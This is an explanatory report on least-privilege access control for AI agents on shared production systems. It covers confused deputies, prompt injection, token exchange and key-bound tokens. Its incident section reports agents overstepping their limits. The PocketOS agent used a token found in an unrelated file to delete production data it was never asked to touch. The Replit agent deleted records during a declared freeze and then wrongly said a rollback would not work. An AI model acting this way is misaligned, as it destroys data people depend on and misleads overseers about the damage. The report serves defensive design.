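# Least-privilege access control for AI agents on shared production systems

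## What does least privilege mean for an AI agent in production?

Least privilege is a computer security rule that a program or person should have only the access needed for the current job. Companies now have to work out how to apply it to AI agents, which are language models that work on a task by choosing and calling software tools over many steps. These agents read and change live databases, code repositories and business software that staff, customers and other programs depend on.

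Suppose an online shop keeps its product catalogue in a database in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and at three in the morning the web application that uses it starts returning errors. Microsoft sells an agent for this work, Azure SRE Agent, which can operate Microsoft's main database services, storage and networks. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping live services running. Microsoft's training exercise *Optimizing Azure Reliability using Azure SRE Agent* stages almost the same incident, in which an authorisation failure breaks a catalogue application. The agent investigates, explains the fault, proposes a repair, waits for approval, carries out the repair and verifies the result.

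### From the engineer's request to the database

Suppose the request begins with an engineer, who wrote an instruction the evening before telling the agent to find the cause and restore service if the catalogue fails. When the alert fires, the harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, sends the model that instruction, the text of the alert and a list of available tools. Many harnesses find and call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for the servers that offer them. The model can only return text, but that text may include a tool call, a structured request to read, change or send something outside the model. In this example, the tool call is a request to search the application's logs.

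The harness carries out the call, attaching a credential, the digital proof of the caller's identity, to the search. The request then reaches an enforcement point, where software outside the model allows or refuses it. If the log service accepts the request, the harness adds the returned lines to the model's context and the model produces its next call. This repeats until a call reaches the database. The database is shared state, meaning that customers, accounting software and perhaps other agents read and write the same tables while the agent works.

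The operator largely decides what the credential permits. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, each agent gets its own identity, which has no permissions if the operator assigns it no resources. The operator also chooses the agent's permission level. A Reader agent can inspect the catalogue's resources and query its logs, but to restart the application it must ask an administrator and use that administrator's permissions for that one operation. A Privileged agent has additional roles that let it change resources directly once it has approval.

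At either level the agent has standing access, meaning permissions that stay in force whether or not the current task needs them. Even at the Reader level, Microsoft gives every agent a role across the whole subscription (the customer's Azure account) that lets it close alerts and update monitoring settings. For the catalogue incident, permission to change the monitoring of unrelated services is an over-grant, a permission the task does not need. An under-grant withholds a permission the task does need, as when a Reader agent finds the fault overnight and no administrator is available to lend it the permission to act. Monitoring settings are also closely related to control-plane state, meaning the permission rules, credentials, task templates, deployment settings and logs that govern the agents themselves. An agent that can change monitoring settings may change what its operator later sees.

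### Two principles from 1975

The terms for judging such grants come from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which dealt with machines that many people used at once and that had to give each user different authority. Under the principle of least privilege, every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges necessary to complete the job. Under complete mediation, the system must check every access to every object for authority. An operator needs both, because carefully restricting the alert agent's log tool protects very little if the agent also has a general command-line tool that reaches the database with an administrator's password.

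Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and therefore the unit of accountability. In the catalogue incident, the engineer, the shop, the agent and the database service are all principals. Saltzer and Schroeder also warn that the intruder in a shared system may be "an otherwise legitimate user". An alert agent that deletes the wrong table fits that description because its credential is valid.

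Authentication checks the credential to verify who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that principal may do. A valid credential can establish that a request came from the alert agent, but not whether the agent may empty the orders table tonight. Microsoft makes the same distinction for SRE Agent's connections to other companies' clouds, where a trust setting determines which identity can authenticate and the cloud's own access rules determine what that identity can reach.

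Operators commonly write authorisation rules that are either role-based, attaching permissions to a job, or attribute-based, depending on facts about the requester, the object, the action and the circumstances. An airline example in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper illustrates both. Boarding agents may print passenger lists and reservation agents may not, which is a role-based rule. But boarding agents may print only the lists for flights they are responsible for, which is an attribute-based condition. For the alert agent, a role might permit restarts in general, and an attribute-based rule might limit them to the application named in an open alert.

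Role-based and attribute-based access control both have trouble with agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, finds roles too coarse for decisions about individual tool calls. Attributes are finer, but they are only as reliable as their source. If the model itself reports that a restart concerns the open alert, the rule depends on information from the component it is supposed to restrict.

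### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

A program can pass every check and still do harm on behalf of someone who had no right to ask. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the standard case, which comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Customers who ran Tymshare's compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare's engineers had given the compiler permission to write to files in SYSX, the system directory where it was stored, so that it could keep usage statistics there. The billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. One customer learned the file's name and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

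Hardy found no faulty line of code. The code had been correct until the engineers gave the compiler its licence. Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because customers had good reasons to send output to other directories, some requests to write in SYSX might be legitimate, and BILL was only one of several sensitive files. The problem arose because the compiler drew authority from two sources, its licence and the customer who ran it, and had no way to specify which one applied to a particular write. The engineers then added a system call that let the compiler switch between the two, but some applications soon turned out to need more than two.

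The licence is an example of ambient authority, which a program has because of the identity it runs under and can use merely by naming a resource. UT Austin's lecture *Confused Deputy* attributes the problem to too much ambient authority. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name. The customer had no capability for BILL, so he could not have directed the compiler to write there.

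A confused deputy is a program induced to use its legitimate authority by someone who lacks that authority. The alert agent is vulnerable to this because it acts on an engineer's request with the operator's permissions, while text from logs, tickets and web pages enters the same context. Surapani and colleagues point to differences from the original case that make the problem worse: the agent chooses its actions probabilistically, the authority behind it is spread across several people and programs, and the harmful request can arrive as a sentence inside a document, whereas the compiler in the original case received an explicit file name.

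### How an agent differs from a service account

Companies have long given programs their own accounts, usually called service accounts. To set one up for a nightly backup job, an administrator can read the job's code, list the files it touches and grant access to those. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains that this procedure doesn't work for agents because there is no fixed program to analyse, only a task that is described in ordinary language and can change.

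In one example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a platform where programmers keep code and track problems, that the work is done. Least privilege here means the agent can access that issue and write in its comment box, but can't use anything else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. The user then asks for a summary of the issue. The agent no longer needs to write in the comment box, so the system must revise its permissions while text that an outsider may have written is already in the model's context. Clearing the context is secure, but the agent loses what it had learned. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public the general question of how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict at deployment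 which actions an agent will need to take.

The "job" in the 1975 definition therefore has to be the agent's current task. Before the task starts, an operator can set a capability ceiling, which is the most the agent may do during the task. The operator can also issue a task-scoped credential, which works only for that task and expires when it ends. Surapani and colleagues want limits at several levels: the tools the agent can see, the current step's need for the selected tool, the objects and amounts in the call, the data returned, and the authority a sub-agent receives. A short tool list alone does little to limit access, because an agent that handles alerts may still be able to read every customer's address through one general database tool.

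An agent's reach can also grow without any change to its code when somebody adds a tool to the server it uses. A study that Surapani and colleagues cite counted 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

Prompt injection is text in the data an agent reads that the agent treats as an instruction, such as a line in a support ticket that asks for a copy of the customer table. A harness cannot forbid the model to act on what it reads, because much of the agent's usefulness comes from doing so. For example, an agent asked to summarise one GitLab issue may find that the issue depends on another and sensibly summarise both. Tool documentation is also meant to change an agent's behaviour. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish a useful adjustment from a harmful injection by where the text came from and how far it shifts the task, but software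 can rarely establish either with confidence.

Surapani and colleagues treat injection as borrowed authority. The operator authorised the alert agent to read the ticket, not to follow instructions in it, yet the resulting call runs with the agent's full permissions. On this view, an injection's severity depends more on the authority the agent has at that moment than on how cleverly the text is written. This is a good argument for least privilege even where an operator also filters incoming text, because a narrow credential limits the damage from whatever the filter misses.

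Speed also matters because an agent can make a long series of different changes before a person has read the first log entry. A backup script is fast too, but it repeats one known operation. A permission that suited the agent's first step may no longer suit its fiftieth, when the fault is gone but the credential is still valid.

Agents may also delegate work to other agents. For example, the alert agent may start a sub-agent to search the logs, which does not need permission to restart anything. Attenuation is the narrowing of authority each time one principal passes it to another. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, requires that each delegation can only reduce the scope of authority.

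### What "untrusted" assumes about the model

Designers of these safeguards often call the model untrusted, meaning that the safeguards must hold even when the model judges wrongly, whether through error, manipulation or misaligned behaviour. The term does not imply that the model is hostile. Surapani and colleagues' working assumption is that a language model is an unreliable judge of what it has permission to do.

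The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, relayed a news report about a case from August 2026. An AI assistant made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It fulfilled the user's request, but it also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. No attack was reported, so a filter for hostile text would probably not have helped. An account without permission to change other customers' places would have prevented the removal.

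The directorate linked the incident to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that it had published in May with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance places privilege risks first among five categories. In its notice of the release, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, includes privilege escalation among the dangers of agents' autonomy and interconnection. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to enforce strict privilege controls and limit agents to low-risk tasks.

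An agent's access should not depend on a model's judgement, even if that judgement is nearly always right. *Delegation Without Trust* summarises the argument: "If the model gates access, a hijacked model grants access." Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a checker that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99 per cent of the time. An attacker can look for ways to exploit the remaining one per cent, and nobody can prove in advance that a language model will always enforce a policy correctly.

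Enforcing least privilege still requires trusting some components. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a design for checking agents' tool calls, lists its dependencies as the policy engine, the software that wraps the MCP tools, the gateway, the cryptographic keys and the network transport. It also depends on whoever writes the policy to correctly identify the actions a task may perform. When these conditions hold, the design guarantees that a proposed action reaches a tool only if it satisfies the policy. If the policy allows the alert agent to delete a table, a mistaken deletion will still go through.

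### Five layers of authority, and the tool call as a proposal

To say whose authority an agent is exercising, Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals in five layers, which they number from zero.

| Layer | Principal | In the catalogue incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | User | The engineer who asked for service to return |
| 1 | Operator | The shop, which configured the agent, chose its tools and supplied its credentials |
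| 2 | Main agent | The alert agent, which plans the work |
| 3 | Sub-agent | The helper that searches the logs |
| 4 | Tool endpoint | The log service and the catalogue database |

Legitimate authority starts with the user and should narrow as it passes down the chain. The operator can prohibit something the user asks for, and may also offer a tool the user has no right to use. The numbering gives the order of authority, but real systems branch and merge. Endpoints are also sources of text. A ticket system, for example, receives the agent's requests and returns whatever outsiders have typed into it. The review therefore keeps a record of who passed authority to whom, separate from a record of where each piece of content came from, and deciding on a tool call requires checking both records.

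Adding principals to a system does not necessarily make it safer. *AuthorityLens* (2026) treats the user, the assistant and an AI reviewer in a coding system as separate principals and examines which groups of them can cause a given outcome, such as deleting a file outside the workspace. If the reviewer must agree before the assistant acts, more principals have to act together to delete the file. But a new sub-agent with a copy of the assistant's permissions adds another principal that can delete it alone.

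The review's central claim is that a model's decision to call a tool is only a proposal. Suppose the log search turns up a permissions error, and the alert agent's model responds with a call to change the database's access rules. At this point, the call is only structured text held by the harness. Before it takes effect, software outside the model should establish the chain of principals behind it, the operation, the target, the arguments, the scope that the user and operator delegated, the time and session, and the origin of the content that prompted it. The engineer did ask for service to be restored, but if the shop's policy lets the agent restart applications and reserves access rules for administrators, the software refuses the call or sends it to an administrator, even if the model's diagnosis is sound.

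*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) describes agent frameworks that control which tools a model can see but then accept any well-formed call to them. A support agent with a refund tool can then set the amount and destination of a payment itself, so the framework in effect leaves the authorisation decision to the model.

Surapani and colleagues accept that training can make models propose fewer unauthorised actions, and they welcome it as a first filter. Their case for an outside check rests mainly on principles they acknowledge are decades old. They judge that few documented deployments make every consequential action traceable, bounded and open to challenge from end to end. The large cloud providers already restrict the kinds of tools an agent may call, but their credentials do not encode the task that justifies a call. A restart during the catalogue incident can therefore look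 the same to the receiving service as one on a quiet night.

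## What has gone wrong when agents held broad production access?

On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. The agent had been given a different task, but its deletion request carried a valid credential. Both PocketOS and its hosting company published accounts, so this case is better documented than most.

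### PocketOS, April 2026

The agent was Cursor, an AI code editor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to the founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system where developers try out changes, when it ran into a credential that did not match. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a block of disk storage, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems.

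To do this the agent needed a token, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane and Railway both say it was a Railway token, but some later retellings get this wrong. Smith (2026), for example, writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent found a key to Amazon's cloud. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, adds that the token was on the user's own machine and covered the whole account, the widest of Railway's four levels of access.

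Crane and Railway disagree about whose mistake that was. Crane says that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that nothing warned him when he created this one. Abdelwahab replies that Crane could have chosen a token for a single project or environment, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token produced the broadest one. Both are partly right. A token confined to staging would probably have prevented the loss. But apart from a route for third-party apps, the options Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works, not which operations it can perform, so a token that could manage production's domains could apparently delete production's data too.

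When a person deleted a volume in Railway's web dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it, but the programming interface that the agent called erased it at once, without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups that Railway kept with the volume. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

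Crane wrote his post before the recovery, so it reads as an account of permanent loss. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Railway's chief executive told ABC News that the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). The deletion had not reached the separate disaster backups that Railway kept at another site. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too.

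### Claude Opus 5, July 2026

*База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026) describes how the developer of a personal website was reworking its comparison pages with Claude Opus 5. The developer connected the agent directly to the live database, hosted by Supabase, and let it run commands and repair the database's structure by itself. The developer had therefore deliberately given the agent the credential it used.

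The agent used Prisma, a tool that changes a database's structure through recorded steps called migrations. To plan a change, Prisma emptied a disposable "shadow" database and replayed the migrations there. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the shadow database's address, so Prisma emptied the live database and began to rebuild it from an outdated set of migrations.

Nothing checked whether the two addresses were the same. Writing for Prisma's maker, Madden (2026) says in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that the tool wiped the shadow database at the start of every run without a confirmation prompt. Madden adds that the documentation could only warn users not to enter the same address twice. Prisma's newest version has no shadow database.

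All 22 tables were gone within about ten minutes of the agent starting work. They had held nearly 130 entries about software tools, 21 comparison set-ups, and the site's users and reviews. The old migrations recreated the tables empty, except for two that they did not include. Backups covered only part of the loss. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* records that the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. The evidence is weaker than for PocketOS because it comes mainly from the developer's own posts.

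A filter that looks for words such as "drop" or "delete" might have let this command through, because the command's stated purpose was to compare two versions of a database's structure. A database login without permission to remove tables would have stopped the command, whatever it was called.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with the agent from Replit, a platform for making software by describing it. The app was a front end for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

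According to SaaStr's own account, Replit used one database for both development and live data. The agent's ordinary session was connected to it, so the agent did not have to look for a credential. It had never occurred to Lemkin's team that development and live data shared a database. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it in eleven all-caps warnings, but Replit offered no way to enforce it. After some queries returned no results, the agent ran commands that deleted records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

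The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. He recovered the data anyway (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). The Stack quotes Replit's chief executive as saying that the company had backups and a one-click restore. An agent's statements after an incident are therefore poor evidence of what data has survived. They are also weak evidence of why the agent acted. The PocketOS agent's written "confession", which Crane published, is text that the model produced afterwards in answer to a question. An investigator would do better to start from the request the service received.

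### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

GeekWire reports that Amazon has confirmed an outage at its cloud business, AWS, but disputes the cause. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. The published accounts do not specify what task the engineers had given Kiro.

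Kiro used an engineer's role, which an Amazon spokesperson told The Stack had "broader permissions than expected". There was no review by a second person, according to Financial Times details reported by The Decoder. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but users configure which actions it can take.

In its public reply, Amazon calls the outage "user error" and says it affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. No customer contacted the company about it, and neither side reports any lost data. Amazon neither confirms nor denies in the reply that Kiro deleted the environment, but says it now requires peer review for production access. It also rejects the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the other event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

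### What the failures had in common

| Incident | Where the credential came from | Did test work and live data share access? | Could the same access destroy backups? | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | An unrelated file on the user's machine | Yes, through one account-wide token | Yes, those kept with the volume | Railway's off-site copies |
| Claude Opus 5 | The developer | Yes, the live database served as the test one | Unknown | Partial backups and data held elsewhere |
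| Replit | The platform's normal connection | Yes, through a single database | Unknown, but a rollback still worked | The platform's saved state |
| Kiro | An engineer's over-broad role | Unknown | Unknown | No report of data loss |

An agent that can run commands on a developer's machine can use any credential it can read there, an ordinary case of ambient authority. Railway now points customers to its MCP server, which has users log in through a browser and choose which projects to expose, without storing a token on disk. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool on a permitted project, so Abdelwahab goes too far in saying that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent "to go rogue". Madden is more cautious about Prisma's own protections, saying that no tool can stop a process that holds the database's login from opening a connection and running any command.

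### Keeping test and production apart

If one credential opens both the test and production databases, an agent working in test can still access production. The agent's session should hold only the test credential, and changes should reach production through a separate step that runs under someone else's authority.

Replit has moved most of the way to this arrangement. According to its current documentation, its agent can change the development database but can only read production, through a copy that Replit keeps up to date. Changes to the structure of the development database still reach production when the user publishes the app. Replit flags those that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a migrated copy, and waits for approval. The user still needs to review the changes carefully, because if the agent has renamed a column, publishing deletes the column's data unless the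 user confirms the rename.

Replit's restriction on its own production database may offer no protection for other databases an app uses. Replit warns that an app may be using a different database whose login the user added to the app's stored secrets. The agent can check those secrets. Copying an app could cause a similar problem under an older system, because the copy kept the original's database address and both apps then used the same data. Replit shut down those shared databases in June 2026.

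In July 2026, Prisma's maker announced a service for its own hosted databases that would test a migration on a copy of production, take a backup and then apply the migration. The agent would have a token for requesting migrations but no database login.

### Keeping backups out of the agent's reach

Crane had backups, but the same token could delete both the data and the backups. Alexey Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud systems from configuration files, suffered a similar loss. His post *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under the name alexeyondata, describes how an agent ran a Terraform command that wiped the systems behind his course platform. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that the recovery snapshots were also deleted, and that the agent had advised him against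 putting two of his sites on the same infrastructure. He eventually got the database back.

Who can delete the backups therefore matters more than how many there are. An operator can keep at least one copy under a separate account whose credentials are not on the agent's machine. If the agent must create backups, its credential can let it add copies but not delete or overwrite old ones. A deletion delay, such as Railway's 48 hours or Replit's seven days for removed databases, gives people time to notice the deletion if the agent's credential cannot cancel the delay.

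The separate copy also has to be recent, and somebody has to have tested restoring it. The three-month-old backup that Crane first used got PocketOS running again, but without three months of bookings. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* relayed a Swedish newspaper's report that an agent with access to a production server had deleted a finished season of a television competition. The programme director blamed a failed backup system. The raw footage survived, but the editors had to cut the season again. Restoring even a good backup can also undo changes that others have made since it was created.

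### Were these ordinary operator errors?

Amazon argues that the Kiro outage could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. The same argument fits much of the other evidence. Grigorev takes responsibility for his loss, rather than blaming the AI, in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. TV4, the channel that commissioned the television series, attributed the deletion to "the human factor". People also destroyed production systems long before agents arrived. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* presents the 48-hour delay as a remedy for engineers who apply the wrong configuration file. Madden says that older versions of Prisma suggested a command that empties the database whenever they reached a state they could not handle, and that people followed the suggestion before agents did.

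Operator error explains well why each deletion was possible, but it explains less well why the agent attempted it. PocketOS wanted a fault in staging fixed, and Lemkin had ordered a freeze. An engineer might have misread either situation, but few would search unrelated files for a token and use it to delete storage without asking a colleague.

In the PocketOS case, Railway had protected its dashboard, where people might click the wrong thing. It had left its programming interface unprotected because deployment scripts relied on commands running immediately, and a script normally repeats steps that somebody has already checked. The agent improvised as a person would, but used the interface meant for scripts. Madden describes a similar problem with database tools. When a tool refuses a risky command in an automated run, its error message often names the option that overrides the refusal, and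 an agent trying to finish its task may add that option.

Whether one blames the operator or the agent makes little practical difference for access control. Amazon blames the user and Madden blames the tools, yet both companies responded by restricting what a single request can do to production. The distinction matters more when the agent has no access of its own. In a separate reply about outages in its retail business in early 2026, Amazon says one involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Narrower permissions for the tool would not have prevented that outage, because the engineer made the change.

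### How often does this happen?

These cases show that broad access can turn one bad decision into a serious loss, but not how often it does. People publicise dramatic incidents, and Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views. Few people write about an agent that completed a migration correctly or a deletion that a permission check blocked. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet, and the Kiro outage became widely known because people familiar with it spoke to a newspaper.

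How a company classifies incidents also affects how many are attributed to AI. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC and the Financial Times, reports that an internal Amazon document first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but that the reference was removed before staff met to discuss it. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by Cyera, a company that sells AI security products, gives the largest count: 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The count is useful for finding the original records, which a researcher would need to check for duplicates and for errors like the one about the PocketOS credential. A single event can produce several reports, and the AI Incident Database's entry on the Opus 5 case gathers three. The database also generally includes only incidents already reported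 elsewhere, so its coverage is skewed toward those that the press and social media users choose to report.

Even a perfect list of 188 cases would not show how often agents damage production. Calculating that rate would require the number of sessions in which agents could change production and the share that ended in damage. Comparing agents with engineers would require the same figure for engineers doing the same work. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but its public replies don't include these figures. An operator can learn more about its own exposure by measuring which permissions its agents hold but never need.

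## Whose authority does an agent use, and how is it passed on and withdrawn?

In the PocketOS and Kiro incidents, the agents used credentials belonging to a company's account and an engineer, respectively, rather than their own. Operators have to decide whose authority an agent will use before they can limit that authority.

### Borrowed, separate and delegated authority

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use a person's login. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post that draws on public comments about agent identity, people commonly share their passwords with agents or run agents locally under their own accounts. The records then list the agent's changes under the name of an engineer who may never have seen them, and a mistake by the agent can affect anything the engineer has permission to change.

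Technical standards call this impersonation. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines it as an arrangement in which the receiving service cannot tell the borrower from the person. An operator can still limit a borrowed credential to certain permissions, a short period or a single use. These limits reduce the damage a mistake can do, but the records still name the person instead of the borrower.

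The operator can instead give the agent its own identity and permissions. Microsoft recommends a dedicated identity for each agent, with a named owner and a documented purpose. The records then distinguish the agent's changes from the engineer's, and the operator can disable the agent without locking anyone out. A mistake by the agent can still affect anything its roles give it access to, and the permissions in those roles tend to grow. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a read-only role, later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants more access than intended.

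Giving an agent its own identity also causes a problem when people with different permissions share it. Suppose the online shop's support staff and database administrators both use the alert agent. The agent needs permission to alter tables for the administrators, so a support worker could get a table altered by asking it. This is the confused deputy problem again, and the database's records would show only the agent.

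Under delegation, the agent acts under its own identity on a named person's behalf, and the service can check both identities. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by Cloudflare, limits each task to what an approved task template, the person's authority and the agent service's authority all allow. The owner of the data can restrict access further. A support worker therefore can't use the agent to exceed their own permissions, and an agent working for an administrator doesn't receive permissions unrelated to its task.

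Delegation is the best of these arrangements when a person has asked for the work. It is less suited to a job triggered by a schedule or an overnight alert, because nobody is present to delegate. The agent may then need its own authority and a record of who approved the standing instruction.

Products mix these arrangements. At its Reader level, Azure SRE Agent inspects systems under its own identity but borrows an administrator's permissions to make a change. Microsoft warns that when a team has not settled which identity applies, investigators may learn which tool the agent called but not who authorised the call.

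### What each credential proves

| Credential | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Static API key | The caller has a copy of the key | Who the caller is and on whose behalf it acts |
| Ordinary OAuth token | An issuer granted certain permissions until a certain time | Whether the caller is the program that received the token |
| Workload identity | Which program the issuer identified, after checking where and how it runs | Who asked for the action and whether policy allows it |
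| Sender-constrained token | The same as an OAuth token, and that the caller can use a matching private key | What caused the program to make the request |

A static API key is a long-lived string that a program sends with every request. NIST points out that anyone who obtains the key can use it, and that people often leave keys in configuration files and logs. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft of best practices for agents, advises against static keys altogether, partly because operators find them hard to replace.

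OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to a service without giving it a password. An authorisation server issues an access token, which specifies the permissions granted (the scope) and usually the service where the token works (the audience) and an expiry time. An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, meaning that anyone who presents it can use it. A short expiry time reduces the harm from theft, but a stolen token still works until it expires.

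A workload identity lets a running program, or workload, authenticate without a stored password. In SPIFFE, a common system for this, software checks facts about the program and its platform before issuing a short-lived credential. *Workload Identity Practices* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2026) describes how cloud and container platforms already supply such credentials. *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (IETF, 2026) requires the program to prove that it holds a private key, although SPIFFE also has a bearer format, which needs no such proof.

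The check applies to the program around the model. It can establish that the shop's approved harness made a request, but the model may have proposed that request after reading a malicious support ticket. Kasselman and colleagues also require operators to keep every credential out of the model's reach, so that nobody can trick the model into disclosing one.

### Passing authority through two hops

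Token exchange, defined by Jones and colleagues in the standard RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another. For delegation, the program sends the authorisation server two tokens. The subject token identifies the person the request is made for, and the actor token identifies whoever will do the work. The request can also name the target service and the permissions wanted. The server checks both tokens, applies its own policy and returns a new token that names both parties.

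Suppose the shop's catalogue fails at three in the morning, and the engineer is awake and starts the alert agent. The harness exchanges the engineer's token for one that the alert agent can use. When the agent then starts a helper to search the logs, the harness makes a second exchange, with the alert agent's token as the subject token and the helper's own credential as the actor token. The names, permissions and times below are invented, but the fields come from the standard.

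| Field | Engineer's token | Alert agent's token | Log helper's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sub`: on whose behalf | engineer | engineer | engineer |
| `act`: who is acting | none | alert-agent | log-helper, with alert-agent nested inside |
| `may_act`: who may act next | alert-agent | log-helper | none |
| `aud`: where the token works | authorisation server | operations service | log service |
| `scope`: permissions left | read logs, restart application, alter tables | read logs, restart application | read logs |
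| `exp`: expiry | 04:00 | 03:30 | 03:10 |

Unlike the engineer, the alert agent cannot alter tables. The helper can only read logs, and its access ends at 03:10. If a malicious log entry causes the helper's model to propose a restart, the helper's token does not permit it.

The new token was narrower because of the authorisation server's policy. RFC 8693 lets a program ask for fewer permissions, but does not require the new token to be narrower than the old one. An operator therefore has to configure the server to refuse to issue a token that has more permissions than the original or expires later. The server should also authenticate the program making the request, because otherwise anyone who found one token could exchange it for others.

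A token request that lists several services can grant an agent more access than it needs, in a way that is easy to miss. Under RFC 8693, the request covers every listed permission at every listed service. An agent that needs to read the orders database and write to a reporting database should request two tokens, because a single token for both could also let it write to the orders database.

The outermost actor in the nested `act` field is the one making the current request, and earlier actors are nested inside in order, with the oldest deepest. Under the standard, a service must not use the earlier actors in its access decision. The log service can therefore refuse the log helper, but it can't refuse a request on the grounds that the alert agent passed it on. If the shop wants to keep the alert agent away from payroll records even through a helper, the authorisation server has to apply that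 rule when it issues the helper's token.

### Tying a token to a key

Anyone who copied the tokens in the example could still use them. A sender-constrained token prevents this because it works only for someone who also holds a private key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, RFC 9449) describes one way to do this.

The harness first generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. When it asks for a token, it signs a short proof with the private key, and the authorisation server ties the token to the matching public key. Each later request to a service carries the token and a newly signed proof, which contains:

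- a unique identifier and the time of signing
- the HTTP method, such as GET or POST
- the web address of the request, without its query string or fragment
- a hash of the access token, which is a short code computed from it
- an unpredictable value from the service, if the service asks for one.

The service checks the signature, confirms that the key matches the token, and compares the signed method and address with the request it received. Under this scheme, the token that PocketOS's agent found in a file would have been useless on its own, but the scheme would not have helped if the private key had been in the same folder.

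A DPoP proof does not cover the request's body, its general headers, or the query string (the part of an address after a question mark). MCP's standard web transport sends every tool call as a POST to one address, with the tool's name and arguments in the body, so an agent's proof for reading a log could differ from its proof for restarting the application only in the identifier and the time.

Encryption normally protects a request's body on its way to the service, but many companies use proxies that decrypt requests and forward them. In Silverlock's approach, the harness finalises the complete request before authorisation and then sends it unchanged. Kasselman and colleagues describe a form of HTTP message signature that also covers a digest of the body, so the service can detect a changed argument.

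Code running inside the harness is harder to defend against. Secure hardware may stop that code from copying the private key, but Fett and colleagues acknowledge that the code can still get new requests signed while the program is online. The code may also sign proofs dated in the future for use elsewhere, unless the service requires an unpredictable value in each proof. If an agent can run its own commands, the key should therefore be in a separate process that those commands cannot reach.

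### Macaroons

Token exchange involves the authorisation server at every hop. A macaroon is a token that its holder can restrict without contacting a server, by adding conditions called caveats, such as "read logs only" or "before 03:10". Researchers, most of them at Google, introduced macaroons in 2014.

The service that issues the macaroon has a secret key *K* and gives the macaroon an identifier *n*. It then uses HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Without the key nobody can compute the code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. The first signature and two added caveats look like this:

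- *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *n*)
- *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "read logs only")
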